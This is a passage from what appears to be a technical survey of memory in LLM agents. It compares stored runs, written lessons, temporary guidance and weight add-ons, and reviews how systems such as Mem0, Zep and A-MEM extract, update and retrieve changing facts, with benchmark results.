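| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

Agents using lessons outperformed those using stored runs by 3.7 to 6.7 percentage points and needed fewer steps. On a benchmark of real software bugs, lessons raised the share fixed from 34.2% to 38.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On tasks that span several websites, Ouyang and colleagues report an average gain of 4.6 points over the best alternative. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 29 tasks, so that gain would be one or two tasks per model.

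Failed runs contributed to the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.5% of WebArena's shopping tasks with lessons from successful runs alone and 49.7% with lessons from failed runs as well. But adding failed runs to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. Failed runs seem to help when the model is told to look for warnings in them, and to hurt when the system treats them as procedures to follow.

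The judge in step 3 was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. To see how much this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues started with correct verdicts and reversed some at random. Success rates were similar whether the simulated judge was right 70% or 90% of the time, and highest when it was always right. Random reversals are a mild test, though, because a real judge's mistakes can concentrate on one kind of task.

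Lessons also improved when the agent had more than one run to learn from. In a variant of the method, the agent attempted each task five times, and a model wrote lessons by comparing the attempts. This raised the share of WebArena tasks completed by another 2.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

### Agentic Context Engineering

ReasoningBank only adds lessons. Another approach is to keep one document of advice and have a model rewrite it after every task, but a single bad rewrite can erase most of the advice. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier such system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. After 60 steps, the document was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the document to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no document.

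Zhang and colleagues' own method, ACE, avoids rewriting by storing advice as a list of separate items. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful. ACE divides the work among three roles, and the same model plays all three in the main experiments. The Generator attempts a task and notes which items helped or misled it. The Reflector draws lessons from the run. The Curator turns the lessons into a few new or changed items, which ordinary software then merges into the list. The software also compares the items' embeddings to remove near-duplicates.

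Zhang and colleagues tested their method with and without separate items on AppWorld's standard test set. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 53.3% without any advice and 70.3% with itemized updates. When it rewrote the whole document each time, it averaged 56.9%, a gain about one-fifth as large.

The AppWorld results are some of the strongest evidence for storing lessons, because the agent improved even without correct answers to learn from. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% across the standard and harder test sets without advice, 59.4% with advice learned from training tasks and their correct answers, and 57.2% when the Reflector had no correct answers. The agent writes code to operate the apps, so it could learn from whether the code ran. GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B also improved without correct answers.

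Results were less consistent on two tests of financial analysis. In FiNER, the model labels each item in a financial report as one of 139 types, and in Formula it does calculations. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy. "Before the test" means the model built the list from training examples, and "during the test" means it updated the list after each question.

| Source of advice | FiNER | Formula |
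|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| ACE before the test, with correct answers | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| ACE before the test, without them | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| ACE during the test, with correct answers | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| ACE during the test, without them | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet during the test, without them | 68.3% | 62.5% |

On FiNER, the model did worse when it learned during the test without correct answers than when it had no advice. A wrong label doesn't cause an error message, so the Reflector had little feedback to use.

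Occasional bad lessons did less damage. While the system built its list for FiNER, Zhang and colleagues instructed the Reflector to write harmful advice at fixed intervals. Accuracy was 78.3% with no harmful advice, 76.1% when every fifth update was harmful and 66.7% when all of them were. The other updates used reliable feedback, which may have helped the system outweigh the bad advice.

Long lists also cost more to use. On AppWorld, ACE more than doubled the input tokens per task, although most of the list stays the same from call to call, so that part qualifies for the discount on repeated text. Zhang and colleagues note that some tasks need less detail. In the Game of 24, for example, one reusable rule may be enough.

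### How a deleted error can return

Deleting a bad lesson doesn't undo what the agent did while it was following it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues describe how the same error can return through the stored runs. With the calendar agent, it could happen like this:

1. The agent has booked two meetings for a New York user with New York guests. A model reads these runs and stores the rule "Enter the hour the user asks for."
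2. The user asks for a call at 3pm London time. The agent follows the rule and books it for 3pm in New York, five hours late. The calendar accepts the booking, so the software stores the run as a success.
3. A developer notices the rule and deletes it, but the run stays in the store.
4. A model later looks for lessons in the stored runs. It finds a successful London booking and infers "For London calls, enter the requested hour unchanged."

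Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. It differs from copying stored runs because the agent writes the error into a new rule, which can then affect tasks that don't resemble the London booking. A search for copies of the deleted rule would not find the new one because the wording is different.

They also break down the probability that one round of lesson-writing will store a bad lesson in this way:

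P = q × α × η

Here q is the probability that the model draws on at least one run made with a bad lesson in the context. Given such a run, α is the probability that the new lesson is also bad, and η is the probability that the software then stores it. If, for illustration, these were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, their product, the probability of storing a new bad lesson in this way, would be 18%. Excluding affected runs when drawing new lessons lowers q, and checking lessons before storing them lowers η. Deleting the original lesson protects future runs but doesn't remove the runs it already affected.

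The evidence that bad lessons lead to more bad lessons in practice is indirect. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored lesson if the agent's success rate was at least five points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. They then traced each new lesson to its ancestors, the lessons that were in the agent's context during the runs it was drawn from. In most of six settings, new lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than those without one, by up to 55 percentage points. But a lesson about a hard kind of task would be flagged even if it was good advice, and new lessons drawn from runs that used it would probably concern the same hard tasks. The published figures also omit the number of lessons in each group.

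### Writing guidance for one task at a time

Wang and colleagues propose storing past runs and their outcomes, using them to write guidance when a task arrives, and discarding the guidance afterward. They call this design anti-persistence. The agent can still learn from a bad run, but it doesn't carry guidance from one task to the next.

For each task, the software chooses among four modes. It can show the agent the retrieved runs as they are, or have a model write one of three kinds of guidance from them. It makes the choice by looking up the ten most similar past tasks and checking how well each mode did on them. Each past use of a mode earns a reward

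r = y − λκ

where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, κ is 1 if writing the guidance took an extra model call, and λ is the penalty for that call. The software averages the rewards for each mode, giving more weight to similar and recent tasks, and computes

score = average reward + c√(ln N / n)

N is the number of past tasks it looked up, and n is how many of them used this mode. The second term favors modes that the agent has rarely tried on such tasks. At first, the software tries each mode in turn. After that, it picks the mode with the highest score, apart from occasional random choices.

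Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which an agent has to heat an egg and put it on a dining table. In the example, N is 10, c is 0.5 and λ is 0.2, although the experiments used a λ of 0.05.

| Mode | What the agent receives | Past uses | Average reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The retrieved runs and their outcomes | 2 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Imitation | Patterns of action from successful runs | 4 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
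| Strategic | A plan with subgoals, from successful runs | 2 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Corrective | Mistakes to avoid, from failed runs and one success | 2 | 0.65 | 1.19 |

In the corrective mode, the model writes rules based on three failed runs: the agent must pick up an object before heating it, must heat it before putting it on the table, and should go straight to the microwave instead of searching the cupboards. The agent then completes the task in six steps. The software stores the run and the result but discards the rules.

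### Runs, lessons or temporary guidance

Wang and colleagues compared this design with stored runs, stored lessons and a combination of the two. They used three open models on ALFWorld's household tasks, WebShop's online shopping and ScienceWorld's school experiments. After each agent had gone through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, they froze its memory and tested it on separate tasks. The table shows the share of test tasks completed, averaged over three random seeds.

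| Model and benchmark | No memory | Stored runs | Stored lessons | Runs and lessons | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
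| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Stored lessons beat having no memory in all nine settings. Stored runs beat lessons in seven of the nine, and lessons led by about a point or less in the other two, both on ALFWorld. Adding lessons to stored runs lowered success for Llama and Qwen on every benchmark but raised it for Gemma on two of the three. All four designs had the same fixed amount of context, so adding lessons may have lowered success partly by leaving less space for runs.

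Temporary guidance had the highest average but wasn't the best method everywhere. On ScienceWorld, Gemma did slightly better with both runs and lessons. On ALFWorld, Gemma completed 98.0% of tasks with Reflexion, another method the researchers tested. Temporary guidance averaged 9.3 model calls per task, about the same as the 9.5 for stored runs.

The most direct test of discarding guidance compared two versions of the system. Both wrote guidance for the current task, but only one stored it for later use.

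| Model and benchmark | Guidance kept | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Keeping the guidance lowered Llama's ALFWorld score by 28 points, to slightly below its score with no memory, but lowered Qwen's by only about three. This is consistent with weaker models writing worse lessons, though they may also be worse at ignoring advice that doesn't apply.

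Kept lessons may also have done worse for reasons other than error reproduction. With both stored runs and lessons, Llama averaged only 1.15 model calls per ScienceWorld task, compared with 5.25 with stored runs alone, so many of its attempts must have ended almost immediately. Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with the agent giving up early, but did not establish the cause.

Temporary guidance's advantage over stored runs also depends on the settings. With Qwen on WebShop, the researchers varied how quickly old results lose weight, how many runs to retrieve and how many past tasks to look up. Success rates ranged from 44.7% to 50.0%, below the 50.7% for stored runs. On ALFWorld, temporary guidance stayed ahead by 1.6 to 7.6 points under the same changes. The evidence therefore supports discarding guidance more strongly than it supports this way of choosing among modes.

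These results differ from ReasoningBank's, in which lessons worked better than stored runs. One likely reason is that the stored runs in Ouyang and colleagues' main comparison were all successful, whereas Wang and colleagues also kept failed runs and recorded how each run ended. The two studies also used different models and forms of lessons.

### Grouping runs before drawing lessons

A model can also draw a bad lesson by combining runs that are too different. If it looks for a common pattern in runs from a web shop, a kitchen and a database, it may find only a vague one. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups runs by the procedure they follow before drawing lessons.

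When a new run arrives, the software finds the four most similar runs and the groups they belong to. A model then decides whether the new run follows the same procedure as one of these groups or needs a new one. Large groups can become too mixed, so the software measures how alike the runs in a group are:

R = |x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ| / n

Each x is the vector for one run, scaled to length 1. If all the vectors point the same way, R is 1, and if half of them are at right angles to the other half, R is about 0.71. The software splits any group with more than 50 runs and an R below 0.95. A model then writes one skill for each group. For a new task, the agent receives similar runs from the same environment, along with the skills for those runs' groups, which may also draw on other environments.

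Qiu and colleagues tested this on ten benchmarks, which the agents learned one after another. They used a large collection of existing runs, so this was not a test of whether agents spread their own errors. These are the average scores after learning all ten:

| Model | No memory | Similar runs (Synapse) | ExpeL | Skills without grouping (AutoSkill) | LifeMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 | 39.2 | 41.9 | 33.2 | 44.1 |
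| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.1 | 46.4 | 43.9 | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.0 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 35.8 | 46.5 |

Later learning also improved LifeMem's scores on earlier benchmarks by 3 to 7% on average, while AutoSkill's fell by 6 to 9%. On some tasks, all four memory methods lowered scores. DeepSeek scored 48.1 on web browsing without memory and about 33 to 34 with any of the methods.

Task order also mattered. With GPT-4o-mini, LifeMem's average fell from 44.1 to 39.6 when runs from all the benchmarks arrived in random order. Holding back new runs and adding them in batches of five from the same benchmark raised it to 41.6.

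Runs helped more than skills when the agent already had experience of the environment. GPT-4o-mini scored 42.8 with runs alone, 37.6 with skills alone and 44.1 with both. On unfamiliar tasks, skills alone did almost as well as the full system. In one test, an agent that had learned customer service for a shop had to do it for an airline. GPT-4o-mini completed 32% of the airline tasks without memory and 38% with skills, whether or not it also saw runs. The scores fit a test of 50 tasks, which would make the gain about three tasks. A run from the shop contains actions that the airline's system may not offer, but a general procedure, such as checking the rules before changing an order, can still apply.

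### When a lesson is worth keeping

An agent that discards every lesson has to derive the good ones again each time. To estimate how much a good lesson helps, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for AppWorld, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule for the same situation. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of 30 tasks without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. On this small sample, the agent completed about five more tasks with correct skills and about one fewer with incorrect ones. Because a stronger model wrote the skills, the test doesn't show that the agent could have drawn such good lessons from its own runs.

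They then tried keeping only lessons that passed a check. On WebShop, when GPT-5.5 reviewed each new lesson before the software stored it, the success rate with stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. That was still below the 56.0% reached by the system that writes temporary guidance, and that system's success rate fell to 44.0% when they added the approved lessons to it. They give no uncertainty estimate for either experiment.

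A lesson's effect depends on the tasks where the agent uses it, so a reviewer who thinks a lesson sounds right still doesn't know whether it helps. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) points out that a failed run with a skill loaded doesn't show that the skill was to blame, since the agent might have failed anyway. Results also vary by chance, so a developer has to compare several runs with the skill to several without it.

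A lesson that has passed a test is more worth keeping if the conditions behind it are stable. The date format that a calendar service accepts rarely changes, and the agent needs it for every booking. The user's preference for mornings may change next month, so it is safer to infer it again from recent runs. The software should also record which runs each lesson came from and which lessons were in the context during each run. A developer who deletes a bad lesson can then find the runs it influenced and any later lessons drawn from them.

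### Lessons held in small weight add-ons

Developers can also train lessons into a model's weights. To avoid the cost and forgetting that come with retraining a whole model, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, train a separate add-on for each failure, using a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

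W′ = W + BA

If W is 5,000 by 5,000, it has 25 million entries. An add-on made of B, which is 5,000 by 16, and A, which is 16 by 5,000, has only 160,000. Kansal and colleagues fix A in advance and train only B, so each lesson would change at most 80,000 numbers for a matrix of this size.

After a failed attempt, the model reads its run and writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done. The software then trains an add-on using these examples. Writing the examples and training the add-on take about eight minutes in total on one GPU. The agent tries again with the add-on loaded, and if that attempt fails too, it makes a final one without the add-on. On later tasks, the agent always starts with the unmodified model, and the software looks for an add-on from a similar task only after a failure.

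With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised the success rate from 38.8% to 55.8% on GAIA, from 64.4% to 73.3% on Claw-Eval (office work with simulated email, calendars and other services) and from 51.7% to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks). Much of the gain comes from having more attempts. On GAIA, three independent attempts without lessons solved 49.7% of tasks, and the full method recovered 28 tasks, seven of them in the final attempt without an add-on. On 100 browser tasks, the method solved 54, while three independent attempts solved 55.

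A better test of memory is whether the agent avoids repeating a failure. Kansal and colleagues took 185 tasks that the agent had failed and gave it each one three more times, with up to two attempts each time. The table shows the share of these tasks that the agent solved all three times.

| Benchmark | Earlier failures | Retries without lessons | Stored add-ons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 101 | 6.9% | 19.8% |
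| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44 | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| Claw-Eval | 40 | 12.5% | 20.0% |

The add-ons nearly doubled the overall share of earlier failures that agents solved reliably, from 9.7% to 18.9%, although the difference on Terminal-Bench was a single task.

On GAIA, the full method recovered 27.7% of initial failures, compared with 18.1% for lessons kept in a text file. The choice of add-on mattered. When the researchers deliberately loaded the least similar one, recovery fell to 9.6%, lower than when the model just tried again. Keeping the lessons separate also helped, since a single add-on trained on all the failures recovered at most 16.7%.

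Starting with the unmodified model prevents a bad add-on from spoiling a task the model would have solved anyway. But the agent then has to fail before it can use what it learned, which is a problem if the failed attempt sends an invitation to the wrong people. Something must also detect the failure. In these experiments, the benchmarks' own checks did this, though they reported only the general kind of failure and not the right answer.

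A developer can delete one add-on without affecting the others, which removes some of the usual difficulty of correcting knowledge held in weights. But it is harder to find the right add-on to delete than the right written lesson, because nobody can read an add-on to see what the model learned from it. Add-ons also work only with the model they were trained for, while developers can reuse written lessons with a new model.

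## Keeping stored facts current and consistent

Besides runs and lessons, which record how to do something, agents store facts, such as where a user lives or which database a project uses. A stored fact can mislead the agent if it is no longer true or if nobody ever stated it. Du warns that recalling stale or invented information can be worse than recalling nothing.

Suppose a user tells the calendar agent on January 10, 2026, that they live in New York. On June 15, they mention that they moved to Chicago two weeks earlier. On November 20, they mention that they have been in San Francisco since the first of the month. In December, the user asks for a dentist near home, and then asks which city they lived in during July. The agent needs San Francisco for the first request and Chicago for the second.

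### Extracting facts from a conversation

Many memory systems have a model read each exchange and write down the facts worth keeping. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of one widely used system. The model receives the user's latest message, the agent's reply, the ten messages before them and a summary of the whole conversation. It returns a list of short facts.

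Some facts need rewording to stay true. "Moved to Chicago two weeks ago" is correct on June 15 but misleading by July. Zep, a commercial memory service, uses the date of each message to turn such phrases into calendar dates, as Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Zep*. It would store the date of this move as June 1.

The model can also misread what the user meant. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu et al., 2025) gives the example of a user whose new fascination with parrots made them reconsider an earlier dislike, but the system stored "Dislikes parrots". In another example, the system stored the name of a friend whom only the assistant had mentioned.

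Designers have to decide how an agent's memory should treat the agent's own statements. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes a newer version of its algorithm that gives them the same weight as the user's, whereas the old version often ignored them. This helps the agent remember that it booked a flight for March 3. But if the agent told the user the wrong date, the mistake can now enter its memory as a fact. Recording who made each statement would at least let a later check treat the agent's statements differently from the user's.

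### When a new fact conflicts with an old one

The original Mem0 compares each new fact with the ten most similar stored ones. A model then chooses whether to add the fact, update an existing entry, delete an entry the new fact contradicts, or change nothing. When the user reports the move to Chicago, the model should delete New York and add Chicago. In November, it should delete Chicago and add San Francisco. The agent can then find the right dentist, but it has no record of where the user lived in July.

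Deletion also makes a wrong decision hard to reverse. If the user mentions in August that they are in Boston for the week, the model may mistake the trip for a move and delete Chicago. Chhikara and colleagues avoid this in a second version of Mem0, which stores facts as a graph, with people and places as nodes and relationships such as "lives in" as links. This version marks a contradicted relationship as invalid instead of deleting it.

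In April 2026, Mem0 stopped overwriting facts. Mem0 says overwriting sometimes erased details the agent needed later. If a user has moved from New York to San Francisco, for example, the agent needs both cities to understand "your old neighborhood". One model call now extracts the new facts, and the software adds each as a separate record. When the model reads these records later, it has to work out which of several conflicting ones is current.

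*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that stores linked notes. Each note contains the original text, the time of the conversation, and keywords, tags and a description that a model writes. When a new note arrives, the software finds the most similar old ones. The model selects which to link to it and may rewrite their descriptions, keywords and tags. After the move to Chicago, for example, the model might change the New York note's description to say that it is about a former home. But the method has no separate check for contradictions, so this correction depends on the model detecting the conflict while it rewrites.

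A-MEM's notes have timestamps, but as *Time and Space* (2026) points out about an earlier system, a timestamp belongs to the memory and doesn't show how long the fact held. Zep keeps both kinds of date. It stores facts as links in a graph, each with four times: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and when the system marked it as expired. For the user who moved twice, the entries would be:

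| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Marked as expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in New York | Unknown | June 1 | January 10 | June 15 |
| Lives in Chicago | June 1 | November 1 | June 15 | November 20 |
| Lives in San Francisco | November 1 | – | November 20 | – |

When a new fact arrives, a model compares it with related ones. If two facts contradict each other and their dates overlap, the software sets the old fact's end date to when the new one began. Storing both when a fact was true and when it was recorded helps explain past mistakes. Suppose the agent booked a call on June 10 using New York time, but the user had already moved to Chicago, so the booking was an hour off. The dates would show that the agent had no record of the move until June 15.

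Zep always favors the newer information, which is correct if a user has actually moved but wrong if the user misspoke or the model took a joke seriously. The old fact stays in the graph, so a developer can restore it.

The table compares the systems, assuming that extraction and search both work.

| System | What happens when the user moves | How the agent finds the current city | How it finds the city in July |
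|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, original | The new city replaces the old one | Only one city is stored | It can't |
| Mem0, since April 2026 | The software adds the new city and keeps the old one | The model compares three records | The model compares three records |
| A-MEM | The software adds a dated note, and the model may redescribe older notes | The model compares three notes | The model infers it from the notes' dates and wording |
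| Zep | The software adds the new city and ends the old one's date range | The entry has no end date | The entry's range includes July |

Another option is to keep competing facts and record how well supported each one is. Li, Tian and Zhou, in *Data Management for Agentic Memory*, describe a system called Belief Memory that gives a new fact a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9. Supporting evidence raises this by a "noisy-OR" rule, which in its usual form is

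c ← 1 − (1 − c)(1 − e)

where c is the current confidence and e is the strength of the new evidence. Two pieces of evidence at 0.8 each give 0.96, and the system never goes above 0.99. When new information contradicts a fact, its confidence falls to 0.25, but the fact stays in memory. The formula treats pieces of evidence as independent. If the agent repeats its own mistake and the system counts each repetition as support, confidence will rise without any new reason to believe the fact.

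None of these methods automatically catches a stored fact that a change makes false but doesn't directly contradict. If the user's move to San Francisco is recorded only as a new city, the entry "uses Eastern Time" may remain, and later bookings will be three hours off. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists recent work on this problem, including a test of implicit conflicts called STALE and a system that tracks which facts depend on others. Tracking these dependencies could prompt the agent to check the time zone, the dentist and the route to work when the city changes.

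### Retrieving the version that applies

Storing the right dates doesn't ensure that the agent uses them. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* says Zep can tell where a user lived in February even after they have moved, but *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) says Zep ignores time during retrieval. Rasmussen and colleagues' description supports part of each claim. The search methods they list use meaning, keywords and links in the graph, but Zep includes each fact's date range in the text it gives the model. The agent can therefore answer a question about July if the search finds the Chicago entry and the model reads the dates correctly.

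Ranking memories by recent use can also favor outdated facts. Mem0 slightly boosts memories that the agent has accessed recently and lowers the ranking of idle ones, without deleting or hiding any. If a user who has moved away from New York often asks about friends there, the agent may keep retrieving the old record that the user lives in New York, and the boost will then favor that record.

### Measuring errors as the system writes

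If an agent names the wrong city for a user who has moved, the answer alone doesn't show whether the system failed to record the move or failed to find the record. Chen and colleagues designed HaluMem to test these steps separately. They created 20 simulated users whose jobs, health, relationships and tastes change over time, and generated about 30,000 rounds of conversation with an assistant. For each session, they listed the facts that a system should add or update. They also had the assistant mention false facts that the user never confirmed, to see whether the system would store them. Human reviewers checked 700 sessions and rated 95.7% of the material correct.

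GPT-4o scored the systems and wrote the answers to 3,467 questions from the facts each system retrieved. These are the results on the shorter version of the test:

| System | Facts it should have extracted and did | Accuracy of extracted facts | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mem0 with graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% |
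| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |

The systems mostly failed to record changes at all, and they changed a fact to something wrong in at most about 1% of cases. Chen and colleagues attribute the missed changes to extraction, since a system can't properly update a fact it never stored. The ranking warrants caution because the evaluation used the older Mem0 and involved the company behind MemOS, the highest scorer.

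Systems that stored more facts also stored more false ones. MemOS extracted the most facts, but it ignored only 45% of the assistant's unconfirmed claims, compared with 57% for Mem0. In the longer version of the test, which adds irrelevant conversation until each user's history reaches a million tokens, MemOS ignored 29% and Mem0 ignored 88%. Mem0's higher score doesn't show better judgment, because it extracted only 3% of the facts it should have, and a system that stored nothing would ignore every false claim.

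Later systems store and update facts much more accurately. *MemReader* (2026) reports that its 4-billion-parameter model extracted 96.6% of the required facts on the shorter test, made 94.6% of updates correctly and missed 5.1%. MemOS still answered the most questions correctly. The paper suggests that retrieval and the answering model also limit performance.

### Updates, contradictions and the latest scores

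LongMemEval tests the whole process. Each of its 500 questions depends on one to four conversations placed among many irrelevant ones. Some questions concern facts that changed, and others require reasoning about time. Recent systems score highly. *LycheeMemory V2* reports 92.2% with GPT-4.1-mini on the shorter version. Mem0 reports that its overall score rose from 67.8% to 94.4% when it changed its method in April 2026.

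Mem0's score rose from 79.5% to 93.6% on changed facts and from 51.1% to 97.0% on reasoning about time. One would expect a larger gain on questions about time if deletion had been erasing information about the past. But Mem0 also changed how it searches and began storing the agent's statements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping old facts. The company warns that frontier models and larger contexts can raise scores on this benchmark without any improvement in the memory.

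On BEAM, a benchmark with histories of one million and ten million tokens, the new Mem0 scored 65.0% and 75.0% on changed facts but 35.7% and 32.5% on resolving contradictions. This is possibly because an agent can capture a change by adding a later record, but to resolve a contradiction it has to notice that two statements can't both be true. If the user says in one conversation that they have never lived in Boston and in another that they grew up there, the later statement isn't necessarily right.

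MemoryAgentBench removes that uncertainty by telling the agent which fact to trust. In its conflict test, described in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025), the agent reads a long list of numbered facts. Some later facts contradict earlier ones, and the agent is told to trust the fact with the higher number. Simple questions need one fact, such as the country where someone created a tool. Harder questions, such as where a person's spouse died, require combining several facts. These are the shares of questions answered correctly with a list of about 262,000 tokens, with all the memory systems using GPT-4o-mini.

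| System | One fact | Several facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, list in context | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, list in context | 60% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, list in context | 45% | 5% |
| Keyword search | 48% | 3% |
| MemGPT | 28% | 3% |
| Mem0, original | 18% | 2% |
| Zep | 7% | 3% |

Mem0 and Zep, both built to update facts, did worse than simple keyword search. The test may not suit them, since its facts have serial numbers instead of dates and arrive in large blocks, while both systems are designed for short messages. GPT-5-mini was the only model in the table whose context window could hold the whole list. Much of the difficulty came from the list's length. The thinking model o4-mini answered 80% of the harder questions correctly with a list of 6,000 tokens, but only 14% with a list of 32,000 tokens.

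Papers from 2026 question whether these scores measure the ability to discard old facts. The newer statements in the test are deliberately false, and *CMI-Mem* (2026) notes that the answering model may override a retrieved fact with what it learned in training. A memory system can then supply the right entry and still have the answer marked wrong. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) compares the benchmark with a simple rule that keeps the latest statement, and argues that whether a low score shows a missing ability depends on the questions and the scoring.

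*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) traces many errors on the harder questions to extraction, the step in which the model finds and groups the statements about each fact. The researchers had software keep only the latest statement in each group, which lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a 6,000-token list from 9% to 4%. The model found both of the groups it needed for only 34 of 100 questions, usually because it merged different relationships into one. Similarly, a system that files both "lives in San Francisco" and "works for a New York company" under location might keep only the later one. When the researchers had the model break each question into steps first, keeping the latest statement raised accuracy by 14 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 13 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

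The form of the stored fact can also affect a system's score. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti, the software behind Zep, on 385 difficult cases of replacing and forgetting facts. Graphiti's best result was 24%, on cases involving time limits, and it passed one of 40 cases involving statements that combined several facts. Stores that kept the original text scored 82 to 100% in most categories. The paper attributes part of the gap to Graphiti paraphrasing facts, which loses the wording the test looks for. The scores therefore don't show how often Graphiti failed to retire an old fact.

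### Finding the step that failed

If in December the agent wrongly recommends a dentist in Chicago, a developer can locate the failure by comparing the memory store, the retrieved text and the answer.

| Step that failed | What the developer finds |
|---|---|
| Extraction | The store has no record of San Francisco |
| Updating | San Francisco is stored, but the entry for Chicago is still marked as current |
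| Retrieval | The store is correct, but the San Francisco entry was not in the model's context |
| Use | The entry was in the context, and the model still chose Chicago |

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such failures inside the model. They studied the original Mem0 with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Mem0 uses separate model calls to extract facts, decide how to update the store, and answer from retrieved facts. For each kind of call, the researchers identified internal features that contributed to correct outputs. They then measured how much switching off the ten most important features changed the probability of the model's output, compared with switching off ten random ones.

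In the smallest model, switching off the features for updating shifted the probability by 26 percentage points more than switching off random ones. The effects for extraction and answering were about one point or less, and not clearly different from zero. All three effects were large in the 4-billion-parameter model. Small models therefore seem able to choose an update before they can reliably process the facts involved. In one example, the smallest model replaced a fact about a car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while the 8-billion-parameter model kept the fact about the car. However, the method traces only part of the model's computation, and the smallest model still answered 34% of questions correctly.

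Mao and colleagues also classified 193 wrong answers that the 8-billion-parameter model gave on LongMemEval. They attributed 76 to extraction, 38 to updating, and 79 to the answering step, where the stored fact was intact but the model still answered wrongly. Improving only the update step would therefore have left most of the errors in place.

They then tried to identify the failed step from the final call alone, by switching off each group of features and checking which most reduced the probability of the answer. This identified the right step in 76.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the full log. The difference is about six answers, and the correct labels came partly from another model that agreed with people only 79 to 84% of the time. For most developers, reading the logs is a reasonable first step, especially since switching off features requires access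 to the model's weights.

### Letting people correct what an agent remembers

The user often knows best whether a fact about them is current. Li and colleagues list inspecting, editing and deleting entries among the core techniques for personal memory, and mention ChatGPT's memory settings as an example of user control. Users can also correct Claude Code's notes, which are editable files.

Deleting a stored fact may not remove every copy of it. According to Hu and colleagues, OpenAI's memory feature tracks a user's stated preferences and retrieves material from earlier conversations. In any design of this kind, the agent may still find a deleted fact in the conversation it came from, so the user has to consider that conversation too. Summaries can also preserve the fact. Zep gives the model summaries of people and places as well as individual facts, so a developer who corrects "lives in Chicago"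 should check that the user's summary has also changed.

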